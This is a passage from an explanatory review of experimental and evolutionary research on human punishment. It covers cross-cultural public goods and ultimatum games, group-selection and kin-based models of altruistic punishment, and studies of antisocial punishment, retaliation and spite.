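Nearly all of this evidence came from students in rich countries. Anthropologists had already found that people elsewhere could play the ultimatum game differently. In industrial societies, according to Sigmund, about two thirds of offers are between 40% and 50% of the money, whereas the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26% on average.

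Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) chose populations that ranged from foragers to city dwellers. They ran two punishment games, including a third-party game with a day's local wage at stake, and a dictator game to measure generosity.

In every population, some people paid to punish, and they did so more often as the division became more unequal. Populations varied considerably in how much they punished, and *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* reports that those that punished more also behaved more altruistically.

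Fear of being fined in the game can't explain the generosity, because dictators can't be fined. People may have learned to share because they live among punishers. It is equally possible that a strong local norm of fairness makes people both share and resent those who don't, in which case punishment need not have caused the generosity. A correlation across 15 populations can't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the idea that punishers are generally nasty people in nasty places.

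Researchers later found a similar pattern in children. In an experiment with 4- to 14-year-olds in six societies, third-party punishment developed in similar ways and responded to social norms (ASU News, *A universal human psychological response*, 2020).

### From the laboratory to evolution

By the early 2000s, many researchers had combined these results into an argument about human evolution. People punish free riders even when they gain nothing by it. Cooperation rises when people can punish and collapses when they can't. People in very different societies share the disposition to punish. These researchers concluded that punishment must be a large part of why humans cooperate with strangers. The abstract of *The neural basis of altruistic punishment* (2004), a brain-imaging study, already described such punishment as "a decisive force in the evolution of human cooperation".

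The experiments strongly support the claim that people punish without expecting to earn more later. They also show that allowing punishment raises contributions, at least under the rules of these games. Punishers were anonymous, and fines cost them little. Players who disliked a free rider could not leave the group or refuse to deal with him, as people outside the laboratory often can. Raihani and Bshary suspect that this lack of alternatives inflated the amount of punishment.

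The claim about evolution goes well beyond this evidence, because an experiment on living people can show what a disposition does now but not what it did for the ancestors who passed it on. The games also don't explain why players punished low contributions in particular, since Boyd and Richerson had shown that punishment can sustain any rule. The students already believed that people ought to contribute when they arrived. In their working paper, Fehr and Gächter distinguish the immediate cause of punishment from the evolutionary reason for it and say they are not trying to explain the evolutionary reason.

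### Could the disposition be misfiring?

Critics have proposed an evolutionary explanation for punishing strangers that needs no altruism. If our ancestors lived in small groups and dealt with the same people again and again, punishing a cheat usually benefited the punisher. On this view, people inherited a readiness to get angry at cheats, and they still get angry in a laboratory where they will never meet the cheat again. Punishing a stranger is then a mistake, like flinching at an object that flies towards the camera in a film.

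Such a disposition could spread easily. In the four-player example, where reforming a free rider costs the punisher 4 tokens and brings in 8 a round, the punisher gains on average if the chance of playing one more round together is better than even. If most of our ancestors' dealings met that condition, people who punished every cheat would have lost little on the few they never saw again. They might even have done better than people who worked out the odds each time and sometimes got them wrong.

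Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, replied that people can evidently tell one-off encounters from repeated ones, since they change their behaviour when they expect to meet someone again. They also argued that our ancestors did deal with people they were unlikely to meet again, and that mistakes could be harmful. Selection should then have removed a habit of punishing where it brought the punisher no benefit.

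The Zurich results support the first part of this reply, since players fined a given shortfall more heavily in fixed groups than in reshuffled ones. But people might punish less when they know they are among strangers and still punish more than makes sense, because knowing that a situation is unusual doesn't necessarily stop the anger it provokes. The results therefore refute the objection only if its supporters insist that people can't tell strangers from companions at all.

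Experimental games can't show how often our ancestors met people only once, so the objection remains plausible but unproven. Even if it is correct, a disposition that evolved through repeated dealings in small groups doesn't readily explain how cooperation spread to groups of hundreds, where a punisher gains almost nothing by reforming one free rider.

In *Strong Reciprocity, Human Cooperation and the Enforcement of Social Norms* (2003), Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter argued that neither kinship, nor reciprocity, nor the benefits of a good reputation can explain strong reciprocity as an adaptation. They thought that cultural evolution, or selection acting on groups as well as individuals, could explain it. For that to work, groups with many punishers must have outdone other groups by enough to offset the advantage that second-order free riders gained within them by not punishing. The experiments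 contain no evidence on whether this happened.

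## Models in which altruistic punishment spreads, and their critics, 2003–2025

In 2003, Boyd and colleagues built a model in which second-order free riders gain so little within their groups that fairly rare conflicts between groups can sustain both punishment and cooperation. Critics have since proposed other reasons why punishment might spread, such as that it harms the punisher's competitors or leads others to cooperate with the punisher.

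### Competition between groups

In *cultural group selection*, practices spread because groups that have them do better than other groups. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012) distinguishes three ways this can happen: successful groups may grow faster, their neighbours may copy them, or they may defeat their rivals in direct conflict, which is the mechanism the 2003 model relies on.

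The model simulates 128 groups in which each person follows one of three strategies. Defectors neither contribute nor punish. Contributors give to the common good but do not punish. Punishers contribute and also punish every defector in their group.

Each round begins with contributions. Contributors and punishers withhold by mistake 2% of the time, so there is always someone to fine. After the fines, each person compares payoffs with one other person and is more likely to copy that person's strategy if the other did better. The other person comes from the same group 99% of the time and otherwise from a different one, so strategies can spread between groups. Finally, the groups meet in pairs, and 1.5% of these meetings lead to a fight. The group with fewer defectors is more likely to win, and the winning group replaces the losing one.

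Contributing lowers a person's payoff by 0.2 units a round, whatever anyone else does. Punishing lowers it by another 0.2 if everyone else withholds, and by proportionately less if fewer people do.

| Share of the group that withholds | Cost of contributing | Extra cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.004 |

Without punishment, defectors are always 0.2 ahead of contributors, so contributors decline quickly and groups would have to fight often to save them. With punishment, a defector in a group of punishers loses 0.8, so defectors do worse than contributors once punishers make up more than a quarter of the group. When only mistakes are left to punish, contributors who don't punish are just 0.004 ahead of those who do. Punishers then decline so slowly that an occasional victory over a less cooperative group can make up for their losses.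 Punishment also keeps the groups different from one another, because a newcomer who defects among punishers does badly and few people copy him.

In simulations without punishment, cooperation remained common only in quite small groups, because chance alone will sometimes fill a small group with cooperators but hardly ever a large one. With punishment, cooperation lasted in much larger groups, though less well if groups fought less often or people copied outsiders more. Boyd and colleagues chose parameter values meant to approximate the small-scale societies of human prehistory.

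The simulations began with one group of punishers and 127 groups of defectors. They show how punishment could spread from a group that already practised it, but not how that group came about. Punishing does not directly help a group win a fight, since a group of contributors who never punished would fight just as well as long as its cooperation lasted.

### Helping and punishing as separate traits

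In the 2003 model, everyone who punishes also contributes. Lehmann, Rousset and colleagues (2007) dropped this assumption in *Strong Reciprocity or Strong Ferocity?*. They left out conflict between groups and modelled a population divided into many local groups. Members first help one another or refuse to, and punishers then harm those who refused. Some of the young move to other groups, while the rest compete for a fixed number of places in the group where they were born.

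If a single gene produces both helping and punishing, strong reciprocators can spread even when they are very rare. Let h be the cost of helping, k the cost of punishing, D the harm that a punisher inflicts and R the relatedness between members of a group. Strong reciprocators increase from rarity if

R(D + 2k + h) > h + k.

The benefit of helping does not appear in this formula. Help allows the neighbours to have more young, but those young compete for places with the young of the helper and its relatives, and the two effects cancel out. Strong reciprocators spread because they harm everyone who lacks the gene, which leaves more room for one another's young. Helping only shows who has the gene, and Lehmann and colleagues note that any other visible mark would do. Biologists call such a gene a green beard. In one species of fire ant, workers that carry a green-beard gene kill the queens that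 lack it.

On this account, what looks like norm enforcement spreads for much the same reason as the wasp larvae's attacks on their siblings. The harm must also be severe for punishment to spread. In a group of 50 where a tenth of the young disperse, relatedness is about 0.09. If an individual loses as much by punishing as by helping, the formula then requires the targets to lose more than 19 times as much as the punisher. At the 1:3 ratio of punisher's loss to targets' loss usual in experiments, relatedness would have to exceed one third, which is higher than between half-siblings.

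Punishment spreads less easily if helping and punishing depend on separate genes, because some individuals then punish without helping. Their relatives punish them for not helping, which cancels the benefit of having fewer competitors. Lehmann and colleagues found that rare punishers then spread only if punishing benefits them directly. Helping spreads more easily than punishing. It is favored once the harm from punishment, multiplied by the share of punishers in the population, exceeds the cost of helping. With a harm of 0.2 and a cost of 0.01, this happens when punishers make up more than 5% of the population.

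Helping and punishment can still reinforce each other if something else, such as help between close relatives, makes helping common first. Punishment can then spread, sometimes even when punishers lose by it over their lifetimes, and each additional punisher makes helping more worthwhile.

Lehmann and colleagues deliberately excluded the conflict between groups that drives the 2003 model, so their results do not refute it. When they examined the model's copying rule without that conflict, they found much weaker selection for strong reciprocity than under genetic inheritance. Punishment in the 2003 model therefore depends heavily on groups replacing one another. If ancestral groups seldom did so, the model fails to explain how punishment spread, even if punishers lost little by punishing.

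The other disputed assumption is that punishers reliably contribute. A single gene seems unlikely to control two such complicated behaviours. A cultural link is more plausible, since a child can learn to share and to scold those who don't as a single rule, although many people scold others for things they do themselves.

Lehmann and colleagues also deny that cultural group selection is an alternative to kinship. They define a cultural version of relatedness, which measures how much more likely two people are to have learned a practice from the same source if they belong to the same group than if they belong to different groups. If one teacher instructs a whole group, cultural relatedness can be much higher than genetic relatedness, and strong reciprocity spreads more easily. This part of the dispute is mostly about terminology, since both sides agree that punishers must meet one another more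 often than they would by chance.

Lehmann and colleagues' argument about laboratory experiments is more troubling for supporters of group selection. Fehr and Henrich had denied that people punish strangers by mistake. But if punishing anonymous strangers is a mistake under the theory of repeated dealings, it is also a mistake under group selection, because the disposition would have evolved by helping people who shared a group and its practices. Supporters can reply that people also learn norms that cover strangers, but they then have to explain why groups adopted such broad norms.

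### When punishing pays

The defectors in Lehmann and colleagues' model never cooperate, however often they are punished, so a punisher can gain only from their having fewer young. Gardner and West had argued in 2004 that punishment can benefit the punisher if people adjust their behaviour to who is around them. For example, a man who knows which visitors to the park complain about litter may clear up when they are nearby. Selection can favour punishing as long as people who punish receive more cooperation than people who don't. Kinship can produce that correlation, but so can people cooperating more around those they know will punish them.

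In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) simulated groups in which free riders respond to punishment by cooperating. They think theorists gave up on this idea too early. Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model included it, but most later models treated punishment only as a way to reduce the free rider's payoff, and many theorists concluded that punishers could not survive without group selection.

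In the simulations, each agent inherits separate probabilities of contributing and punishing. These evolve independently, so the result does not depend on the link that Lehmann and colleagues criticised. Once an agent has punished a free rider, the free rider contributes whenever that agent is in the group. Agents learn nothing from seeing others punished. In some simulations, agents spend their lives in one group, while in others they move between overlapping groups, as people in foraging bands do, so a punisher keeps meeting free riders she has not yet reformed.

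Punishment costs far less when agents punish only some of the time. In a fixed group of 25, 24 committed punishers might all fine a free rider at once, although a single fine would have reformed him. If each punishes only one time in ten, he can expect two or three fines and still has a 92% chance of at least one.

Krasnow and colleagues ran 20 simulations of 10,000 generations for each combination of settings, with groups of 5 to 25 members. Punishment and cooperation evolved easily without competition between groups, including at the larger group sizes. Punishing free riders also benefited other members, but it spread because punishers received a share of what the reformed free riders contributed.

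This is good evidence that punishment doesn't need group selection in groups the size of a foraging band. It is much weaker evidence for groups of several hundred, where that share is tiny. The simulations also don't allow agents to punish anyone who has contributed, so a free rider can't take revenge on a cooperative punisher. Krasnow and colleagues acknowledge that allowing people to punish cooperators can change what evolves.

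### Punishing only with enough support

In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010), Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles modeled a different way for punishers to avoid ruinous losses. In earlier models, a lone punisher had to punish every defector. People in small societies seldom take that risk. They gossip about an offender first and punish him when most of the group agrees that he deserves it.

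The model has groups of 18 that stay together for 25 rounds on average. At the start, each punisher gives up some payoff to signal that she is willing to punish. If enough others signal too, the punishers contribute and punish those who don't. Otherwise they do neither, and lose only what they gave up to signal. Non-punishers contribute only after someone punishes them.

The total cost of punishing an offender also falls when more people take part. Punishing one offender alone costs 1.5 times as much as contributing. When four people punish together, each bears less than a tenth of the cost of a contribution, and their combined cost is a quarter of the lone punisher's. This assumption seems reasonable for physical confrontations, where an offender is unlikely to fight back against four people.

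Suppose punishment requires at least four willing people. In a group with exactly four, if one stayed silent, nobody would punish and cooperation would never begin. If cooperation produces four times what it costs, each member gains 72 times the cost of one contribution from full cooperation over the remaining 24 rounds, before accounting for mistakes and fines. Signalling a willingness to punish costs only 1.5 times as much as a contribution. A fifth punisher adds nothing and would do better not to signal.

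Second-order free riders therefore can't take over completely. As they become more common, fewer groups have more punishers than they need, and in groups with just enough punishers, being one is an advantage. The population settles at a mixture of punishers and people who contribute only when they expect punishment. If groups form at random, punishment at this point isn't altruistic, since a punisher who stopped would on average neither gain nor lose.

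Punishers still have trouble getting started in randomly formed groups, because a rare punisher almost always signals alone. Boyd shows that a little relatedness can solve this problem by making a punisher more likely to find others like herself. He uses a value of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. Rare punishers can then spread if punishment requires between two and four people and cooperation produces four times what it costs, but not if it produces only twice what it costs. When four punishers are required, groups achieve about two thirds of the gains that stricter requirements would bring. Similar results hold in groups of 72 and at lower relatedness, if cooperation is somewhat more productive.

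The model also avoids much of Lehmann and colleagues' objection. After the first round, punishers and non-punishers contribute under exactly the same conditions, so punishing is no longer linked to being more generous. A weak link remains in the first round, but according to Boyd, punishment can evolve without it. The assumption about the signal is more doubtful. Signalling must lower the sender's payoff enough to deter people who would threaten to punish and then leave the punishing to others, and it is far from obvious what such a signal would have been in an ancestral band.

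### Tests on living people

If direct conflict between groups shaped the disposition to punish, one might expect people to punish free riders more when their group faces a rival. Rebers and Koopmans tested this with Dutch students in groups of six. Each student had €2 and could keep it or give it to the group. In the competitive version, two groups divided a fixed bonus of €43.20 according to how many members of each had given. Each gift brought every member of the giver's group €0.60 and took €0.60 from every member of the other group. Two other versions had no rival group, but each gift still brought every member €0.60.

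In a pilot without punishment, 70% of students gave when they faced a rival, compared with 38% and 36% in the versions without one. Competition increased cooperation within groups but made it wasteful, since each student went home with €3.60 if all twelve gave and €5.60 if nobody did.

In the main experiment, 122 students decided once whether to give, and could then fine members of their own group at a ratio of 1:3. Students whose group had faced a rival fined free riders more, but did not fine givers more. The fines came after the contest, so they could not help the group win. These students also matched their fines more closely to what they expected others to impose, which accounted for the whole increase in punishment. They seem to have become more willing to join others in punishing, rather than simply angrier. This is closer to the coordinated punishment in the 2010 model than to the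 lone punishers in the 2003 model.

The experiment shows how students respond to a rival group today, but they could just as easily have learned that response from team sports as inherited it from ancestors who fought wars. A negative result would not have ruled out cultural group selection either. As Rebers and Koopmans explain, people would be expected to punish more when facing a rival only if groups had competed directly, not if successful groups had spread by growing faster or by having their customs copied.

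Espín, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2022), in *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, compared cultural group selection with the theory that people punish to deter mistreatment of themselves and their allies. They recruited 320 people in five small towns in southern Spain, some *Gitanos* (Spanish Romani people) and the rest from the majority population. Participants played one round of a public goods game in groups of four, either all of one ethnicity or evenly mixed. *Gitano* free riders went unpunished in all-*Gitano* groups, but in mixed groups both the other *Gitano* and the non-*Gitanos* punished them harshly.

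Espín and colleagues think that the *Gitanos* were protecting their ethnic identity in front of outsiders, while the majority were enforcing a rule that everyone should cooperate. They conclude that only a theory based on group norms can explain the results. That seems too strong, because each *Gitano* has a personal interest in what the neighbours think of *Gitanos*, and could serve that interest by deterring free riders who damage the group's reputation. The experiment makes it hard to believe that people everywhere punish free riders by the same rule, but it can't show whether the different rules spread because the groups that had them outcompeted others.

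Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tried to observe punishment spreading from one generation to the next. Ten students at a time played ten rounds of a public goods game, contributing up to 50 cents a round. They could write anonymous messages, which an experimenter read aloud. Anyone could also pay to impose a 10-cent fine on every low contributor. The fines added up, so if four players punished, withholding was no more profitable than contributing. In the first experiment, each group left written advice for a new group in a later session. In the second, some players returned to play with newcomers. Some of these chains of groups continued for more than a dozen generations.

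Far more players punished when it was free. In the last three generations of each chain, an average of 8.2 of the ten players punished when it was free, 4.2 when it cost 1 cent, 1.0 when it cost 2 cents and 2.6 when it cost 5 cents. In all four chains with a 1-cent price, punishment first fell to a low level, even where the chain had begun with strong advice to punish or with free punishment, and then recovered over several generations.

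Paying 1 cent to fine a single free rider 10 cents is a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:10, which is very cheap. At the usual ratio of 1:3, the fee would be just over 3 cents, and punishment did not clearly take hold at either 2 or 5 cents. However, the same payment did more damage when the group had several free riders, so the ratios are not strictly comparable.

The failures at higher prices are not evidence against the 2003 model, in which punishers lose less as free-riding becomes rarer. Baum and Richerson's students had to decide whether to punish at the same time as they decided what to contribute, and they paid even if there turned out to be nobody to fine. Punishment therefore cost as much in a fully cooperative group as in a selfish one, so the experiment lacked the asymmetry that sustains punishers in the model.

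The successes don't confirm the model either. Groups did not compete, as Baum and Richerson point out, and those that earned more did not leave more successors. Second-order free riders, who earned more by leaving the punishing to others, had no more influence on the next generation than anyone else, because the experimenter read out everybody's advice. Their usual advantage therefore could not accumulate.

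The experiment does show that people can build up a habit of joint punishment by persuading newcomers. In the second experiment, 14% of newcomers punished when no returning player recommended it. A single recommendation made no difference, but when two returning players recommended it, 38% punished. Still, the students didn't always need punishment to cooperate. The first groups in that experiment contributed about 45 of their 50 cents while mostly punishing very little. When punishing cost 2 cents, contributions fell at first but recovered and stayed fairly high, although usually no more than two or three people in a group paid to punish.

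## Punishing cooperators and harming without provocation, 2001–2024

Most of the models described so far let people punish only those who fail to cooperate, but participants in experiments sometimes punish cooperators too. According to *Homo homini lupus?* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013), Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues recorded fines against cooperators as early as 1992, but few researchers paid attention. That changed in 2008, when Herrmann and colleagues reported that students in some cities fined generous players as heavily as selfish ones.

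### Sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues ran the same public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. They chose students so that participants in every city would be similar in age and class background, which makes it less likely that differences between cities came from who took part. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The endowment and multiplier were the same as in the earlier example, and each token a punisher spent took three from the target. Participants did not learn who had punished them.

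The cities differed only slightly in how heavily people fined those who had contributed less than they had. In Boston, for example, students spent an average of 2.74 tokens fining someone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less. Antisocial punishment, the fining of people who contributed at least as much as the punisher, varied far more and was lowest in Boston and highest in Muscat, Oman.

The table lists the cities from the least antisocial punishment to the most, with average contributions out of 20 tokens.

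| | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
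| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston, so the Muscat students were not simply less willing to cooperate. Punishment nearly doubled contributions in Boston and made no difference in Muscat. Herrmann and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of punishment on contributions in five of the 16 cities. Earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase.

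Antisocial fines could have this effect by weakening the incentive to contribute. In the earlier example, a fine of 12 cancels the gain from free-riding. But if players who contribute can also expect a fine of 6, contributing saves them only 6 tokens in fines, and withholding is profitable again. Consistent with this, students who contributed little usually gave more after a fine, but the increase per point of punishment was smaller in cities with more antisocial punishment. Herrmann and colleagues suggest another possible reason: people in some places may feel less ashamed when fined.

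Cities with more antisocial punishment had much lower contributions in the rounds with punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). This doesn't show that the fines caused the low contributions, because students in these cities already contributed less in the first round, before anyone was fined. Comparing groups that started at the same level is more informative. Among these groups, each extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with 2.2 fewer tokens contributed in later rounds, or 1.3 fewer among groups within the same city. Each extra point of punishment for free-riding was associated with about half a token more.

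### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues used two national measures to explain the differences between cities. The first, which they call norms of civic cooperation, is based on survey answers about how far people could justify tax evasion, benefit fraud and dodging fares on public transport. The second is a rating of the rule of law, including the quality of the police and courts and how far people trust them.

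Where people disapproved more strongly of cheating the public, students punished free riders more and cooperators less. Students also punished cooperators less where the rule of law was stronger, but the rule of law had no clear relationship with the punishment of free riders. Each measure was still linked to the punishment of cooperators when the analysis included both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that informal punishment works best alongside effective courts and police, and is a poor substitute for them.

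The statistical support for this is weaker than it looks. The analysis covers about 20,000 decisions about whether to fine someone who had contributed as much or more, but the two national measures have only one value per country, and the 16 cities are in 15 countries. The calculation treats groups from the same city as independent, which probably makes the results seem more certain than they are. With so few countries, almost anything that distinguishes rich democracies from other places will also correlate with antisocial punishment. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* describes a commentary in which the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, and points out that China doesn't fit.

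It is also unclear whether weak rule of law causes people to punish cooperators. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers note in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that a habit of punishing cooperators might itself weaken the rule of law, or that something else might produce both.

Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in societies that psychologists classify as collectivist, where people deal mostly with relatives and close associates. Students there may have seen the strangers in their group as outsiders. If so, they might never fine a generous cousin or neighbour, and we could learn little from the experiment about cooperation in the groups that matter to them.

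### Why people fine cooperators

Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge the most likely explanation for antisocial punishment in most cities. A free rider who has been fined may fine high contributors in return, since they are the people most likely to have imposed the fine. Overall, students who were punished more in one round imposed more antisocial fines in the next. The relationship was strong in seven cities, weaker in two, and not statistically significant in the other seven.

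Revenge can't be the whole explanation, because Bryson and colleagues found antisocial punishment in the very first round, when nobody had anything to avenge.

Low contributors may also resent generous people for showing them up, which psychologists call do-gooder derogation. This resentment doesn't seem to account for most of the punishment. If it were the main motive, one would expect the most generous players to attract the heaviest antisocial fines, but in most cities players spent less on these fines the more the target had contributed.

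Some of the punishers may have wanted more cooperation. A player who contributed 8 tokens might fine someone who contributed 10, hoping they would contribute 15 next time. The target doesn't know who imposed the fine and may take it as a deserved reproach. Bryson and colleagues found cases in which the lowest contributor in a group fined the second lowest, apparently to raise that player's contribution while continuing to free-ride. Sylwester and colleagues report from the same data that in 12 of the 16 cities, people who received antisocial fines did not go on to contribute less. The exceptions were Bonn, Minsk, Samara and Istanbul.

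*The social benefits of "anti-social" punishment* argues that fining cooperators can help sustain cooperation. This happens when conditional cooperators, who contribute only if others do, punish people who contribute regardless, because unconditional contributions make free-riding more profitable. "Antisocial" therefore describes whom people punish, and the aim or effect of the punishment may differ between groups.

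### Punishing to get further ahead

Sylwester and colleagues argue that antisocial punishment is a form of aggression driven by competition for status. If so, it should disappear at a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:1, where fines can't change the difference in earnings between punisher and target.

In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) tested this with students in Zurich. Three players each chose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each earned 36 tokens if everyone cooperated and 20 if everyone defected, but whatever the others chose, a player earned more by defecting. Before learning what the others had done, players stated how much they would spend on fining them in each possible case.

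For 120 of the students, each token spent on a fine removed 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3.3 from a cooperator. For the other 93, each token removed only one. The table gives the percentage of players who fined someone.

| | Fines that cost the target more | Fines that cost both the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators who fined defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Defectors who fined cooperators | 34.0% | at most 2.2% |
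| Defectors who fined other defectors | 40.4% | at most 2.2% |

When punishing cost as much as it took from the target, only one of the 46 defectors punished anyone. Most cooperators still punished defectors, spending about 2.5 times as much as before to take about the same amount from each. Falk and colleagues concluded that cooperators mainly want to retaliate against unfairness, while defectors want to increase the difference between their own earnings and those of the people they fine. Defectors already earned more than the cooperators in their group, so envy of richer players can't explain why defectors fined cooperators.

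Falk and colleagues call the defectors' punishment spiteful, and it fits a competitive form of psychological spite. Alternatively, the higher price may have deterred the defectors. Taking 10 tokens from a cooperator cost 3 tokens in one version and 10 in the other. Cooperators paid the higher price, but defectors may have cared less about punishing.

Other experiments make it difficult to attribute all antisocial punishment to rivalry. Sylwester and colleagues describe a study by Martijn Egas and Arno Riedl (2008), who varied the fee-to-fine ratio among Dutch speakers around the world. Antisocial fines made up 28% of all punishment when fining was cheap for the punisher, and 22.3% and 18.5% in two versions where punisher and target lost the same amount. They still made up 13% when the punisher lost three times as much as the target, even though fining a cooperator then worsened the punisher's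 relative position.

These are shares of all punishment, and people punish less when it costs more, so the number of antisocial fines probably fell faster than the percentages did. Even so, the percentages don't fit well with Raihani and Bshary's statement that antisocial punishment is extremely rare at equal cost. In another study that Sylwester and colleagues review, American free riders who fined cooperators ignored the price. A desire to get ahead probably explains much of the punishment in Zurich, but some people elsewhere fined cooperators even when it put them further behind.

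### Retaliation against the punisher

Most of these experiments hid punishers' identities, so they were safe from retaliation, unlike the woman who tells off a litterer. In the working paper *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) kept Fehr and Gächter's original rules but added a stage at the end of each round. Players who had been fined could see how many punishment points each group member had given them, and could pay to fine those members in return. Identification numbers changed every round, so players could not carry a quarrel into the next one.

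In three sessions with groups that changed every round, the 36 students had 1,080 opportunities to fine someone and used 136 of them. The targets retaliated a quarter of the time. More than half of those who did returned as many points as they had received, and 13% returned more. Average contributions in the three sessions were 2.5, 5.8 and 6.8 tokens, compared with 10.4 in a control session where nobody could retaliate. The size of the difference is uncertain because there was only one control session, with 12 people.

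*Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), the article later published from this research, also found that when free riders could retaliate, cooperators became less willing to punish them, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all. Even rare retaliation can have this effect, because someone who punishes a stranger already takes a loss that mostly benefits others, and a small chance of reprisal increases the expected loss.

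Andrighetto and colleagues found that when participants could communicate, the opportunity to retaliate did not reduce cooperation. Whether punishment improves welfare also depends greatly on the rules of the game. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Rand, 2026) studied 360 versions and found that the effect of punishment ranged from a 43% improvement in welfare to a 44% reduction.

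### Harm without an offence

A person who fines a cooperator in the public goods game may be reacting to something the cooperator did, but in the experiments on destroying a stranger's money, the stranger has done nothing to react to.

In 2001 Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald had participants place bets, gave some of them unfair advantages, and then let them all pay to destroy one another's money. A majority destroyed some, at prices well below what the targets lost. They aimed mainly at the richest players, and many seemed to consider whether the target deserved the money. The targets had broken no rule, so there was nothing to deter, but the unfair advantages did give participants something to resent.

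Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh's "joy of destruction" game (2009) gave players fewer reasons to resent each other. Two players each had some money and could destroy part of the other's at no cost to themselves, so the harm was not costly punishment. When the computer also destroyed money at random, so that victims could not tell whether a person was responsible, players destroyed money in nearly 40% of decisions.

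In Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann's (2011) experiment, participants had to pay to destroy the other player's money. About 10% did so when the victim would know that a person was responsible, according to Watson and colleagues, and more did so when random losses could hide it. Hidden harm can't deter anyone or enforce a norm, so the increase suggests that some people want to harm others but dislike others knowing that the harm was deliberate.

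In their 2024 experiment, Watson and colleagues found a rate of 8.38%, close to the earlier result when destruction was open. Their participants were also anonymous, and the recipient could not respond, but nothing disguised their actions as accidents. Participants could also pay to help the other player, which the earlier games did not allow. The experiment can't separate the effect of this option from other differences, such as calling the other player a "partner", which may have made people friendlier.

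Watson and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether spite spreads when people hear about it. Some participants read that most earlier players, or the highest earner, had reduced their partner's score. Others read that these players had raised it or left it alone. On a scale from −10 (the most harmful choice) to 10 (the most generous), those who read about spite chose 1.25 points lower on average than those who read about generosity. It made no difference whether the example came from the majority or the highest earner.

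Even the participants who read about spite were generous on average. The false reports seem to have made people give less, but there is little sign that they made many people spiteful. Reading a single sentence about strangers only weakly imitates growing up among people who treat one another badly.

The rates in these experiments depend so much on the design that none can serve as an estimate of how spiteful people are. Many people destroy what others have when doing so is free and deniable, but few choose to harm others when it costs them something, is plainly deliberate and competes with an opportunity to help.

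### When models let defectors punish

These findings matter for the evolutionary models because many of the models assume that cooperators are not punished. In the 2003 model of competition between groups, a lone defector among punishers does badly because they fine him. If defectors could also fine contributors, a lone contributor among them would do even worse, because she would pay the fines on top of her contribution. Punishment would then protect whichever behaviour was already common, much as Boyd and Richerson's work on moralistic punishment suggests.

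David Rand and colleagues examined this possibility in *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation* (2010). Earlier models had found that cooperation and punishment can spread together if individuals interact and compete only with their neighbours. When Rand and colleagues allowed defectors to punish cooperators, selection could favour this too, and punishment no longer promoted cooperation. When neighbours compete for places, an individual can benefit from weakening a neighbour, whether that neighbour is selfish or generous.

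A second group of models had relied on people's freedom to stay out of the game. Those who stay out receive a modest fixed payoff, which is more than defectors earn when everyone defects but less than people earn in a group of cooperators. The population can therefore cycle from cooperation to defection to staying out and back to cooperation, which repeatedly gives punishing cooperators a chance to become established. Rand and Martin Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, let every type punish every other. Punishment no longer increased cooperation, and antisocial punishment was common under a wide range of conditions. They concluded that people mostly use punishment to protect themselves against competitors.

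Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite both studies among recent models suggesting that punishment is less likely to raise group earnings, even in the long run, when people can use it in so many ways.

Bryson and colleagues reached a different result when they simulated groups that played a public goods game once per generation, stayed together for several generations and then mixed completely. They could find no conditions in which antisocial punishment spread unless it brought the punisher some additional benefit. The rest of the group gains from the cooperator's loss without having to punish anyone, which is the same free-rider problem that limits evolutionary spite. Antisocial punishment may have evolved more easily in Rand and colleagues' model because individuals there competed with only a few neighbours.

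Bryson and colleagues think the missing benefit is status. An aggressive person may intimidate bystanders as well as the target, so that others hesitate to confront the aggressor later. They think this could reward people for punishing either free riders or cooperators.

Christian Hilbe and Arne Traulsen (2012) also gave punishers a reputation, but reached a conclusion much more favourable to cooperation. In *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders, antisocial punishment or spite*, people can learn how a partner has punished in the past and adjust their behaviour. Cooperation and the punishment of defectors can then spread together even when both are rare, and selection doesn't favour antisocial punishment.

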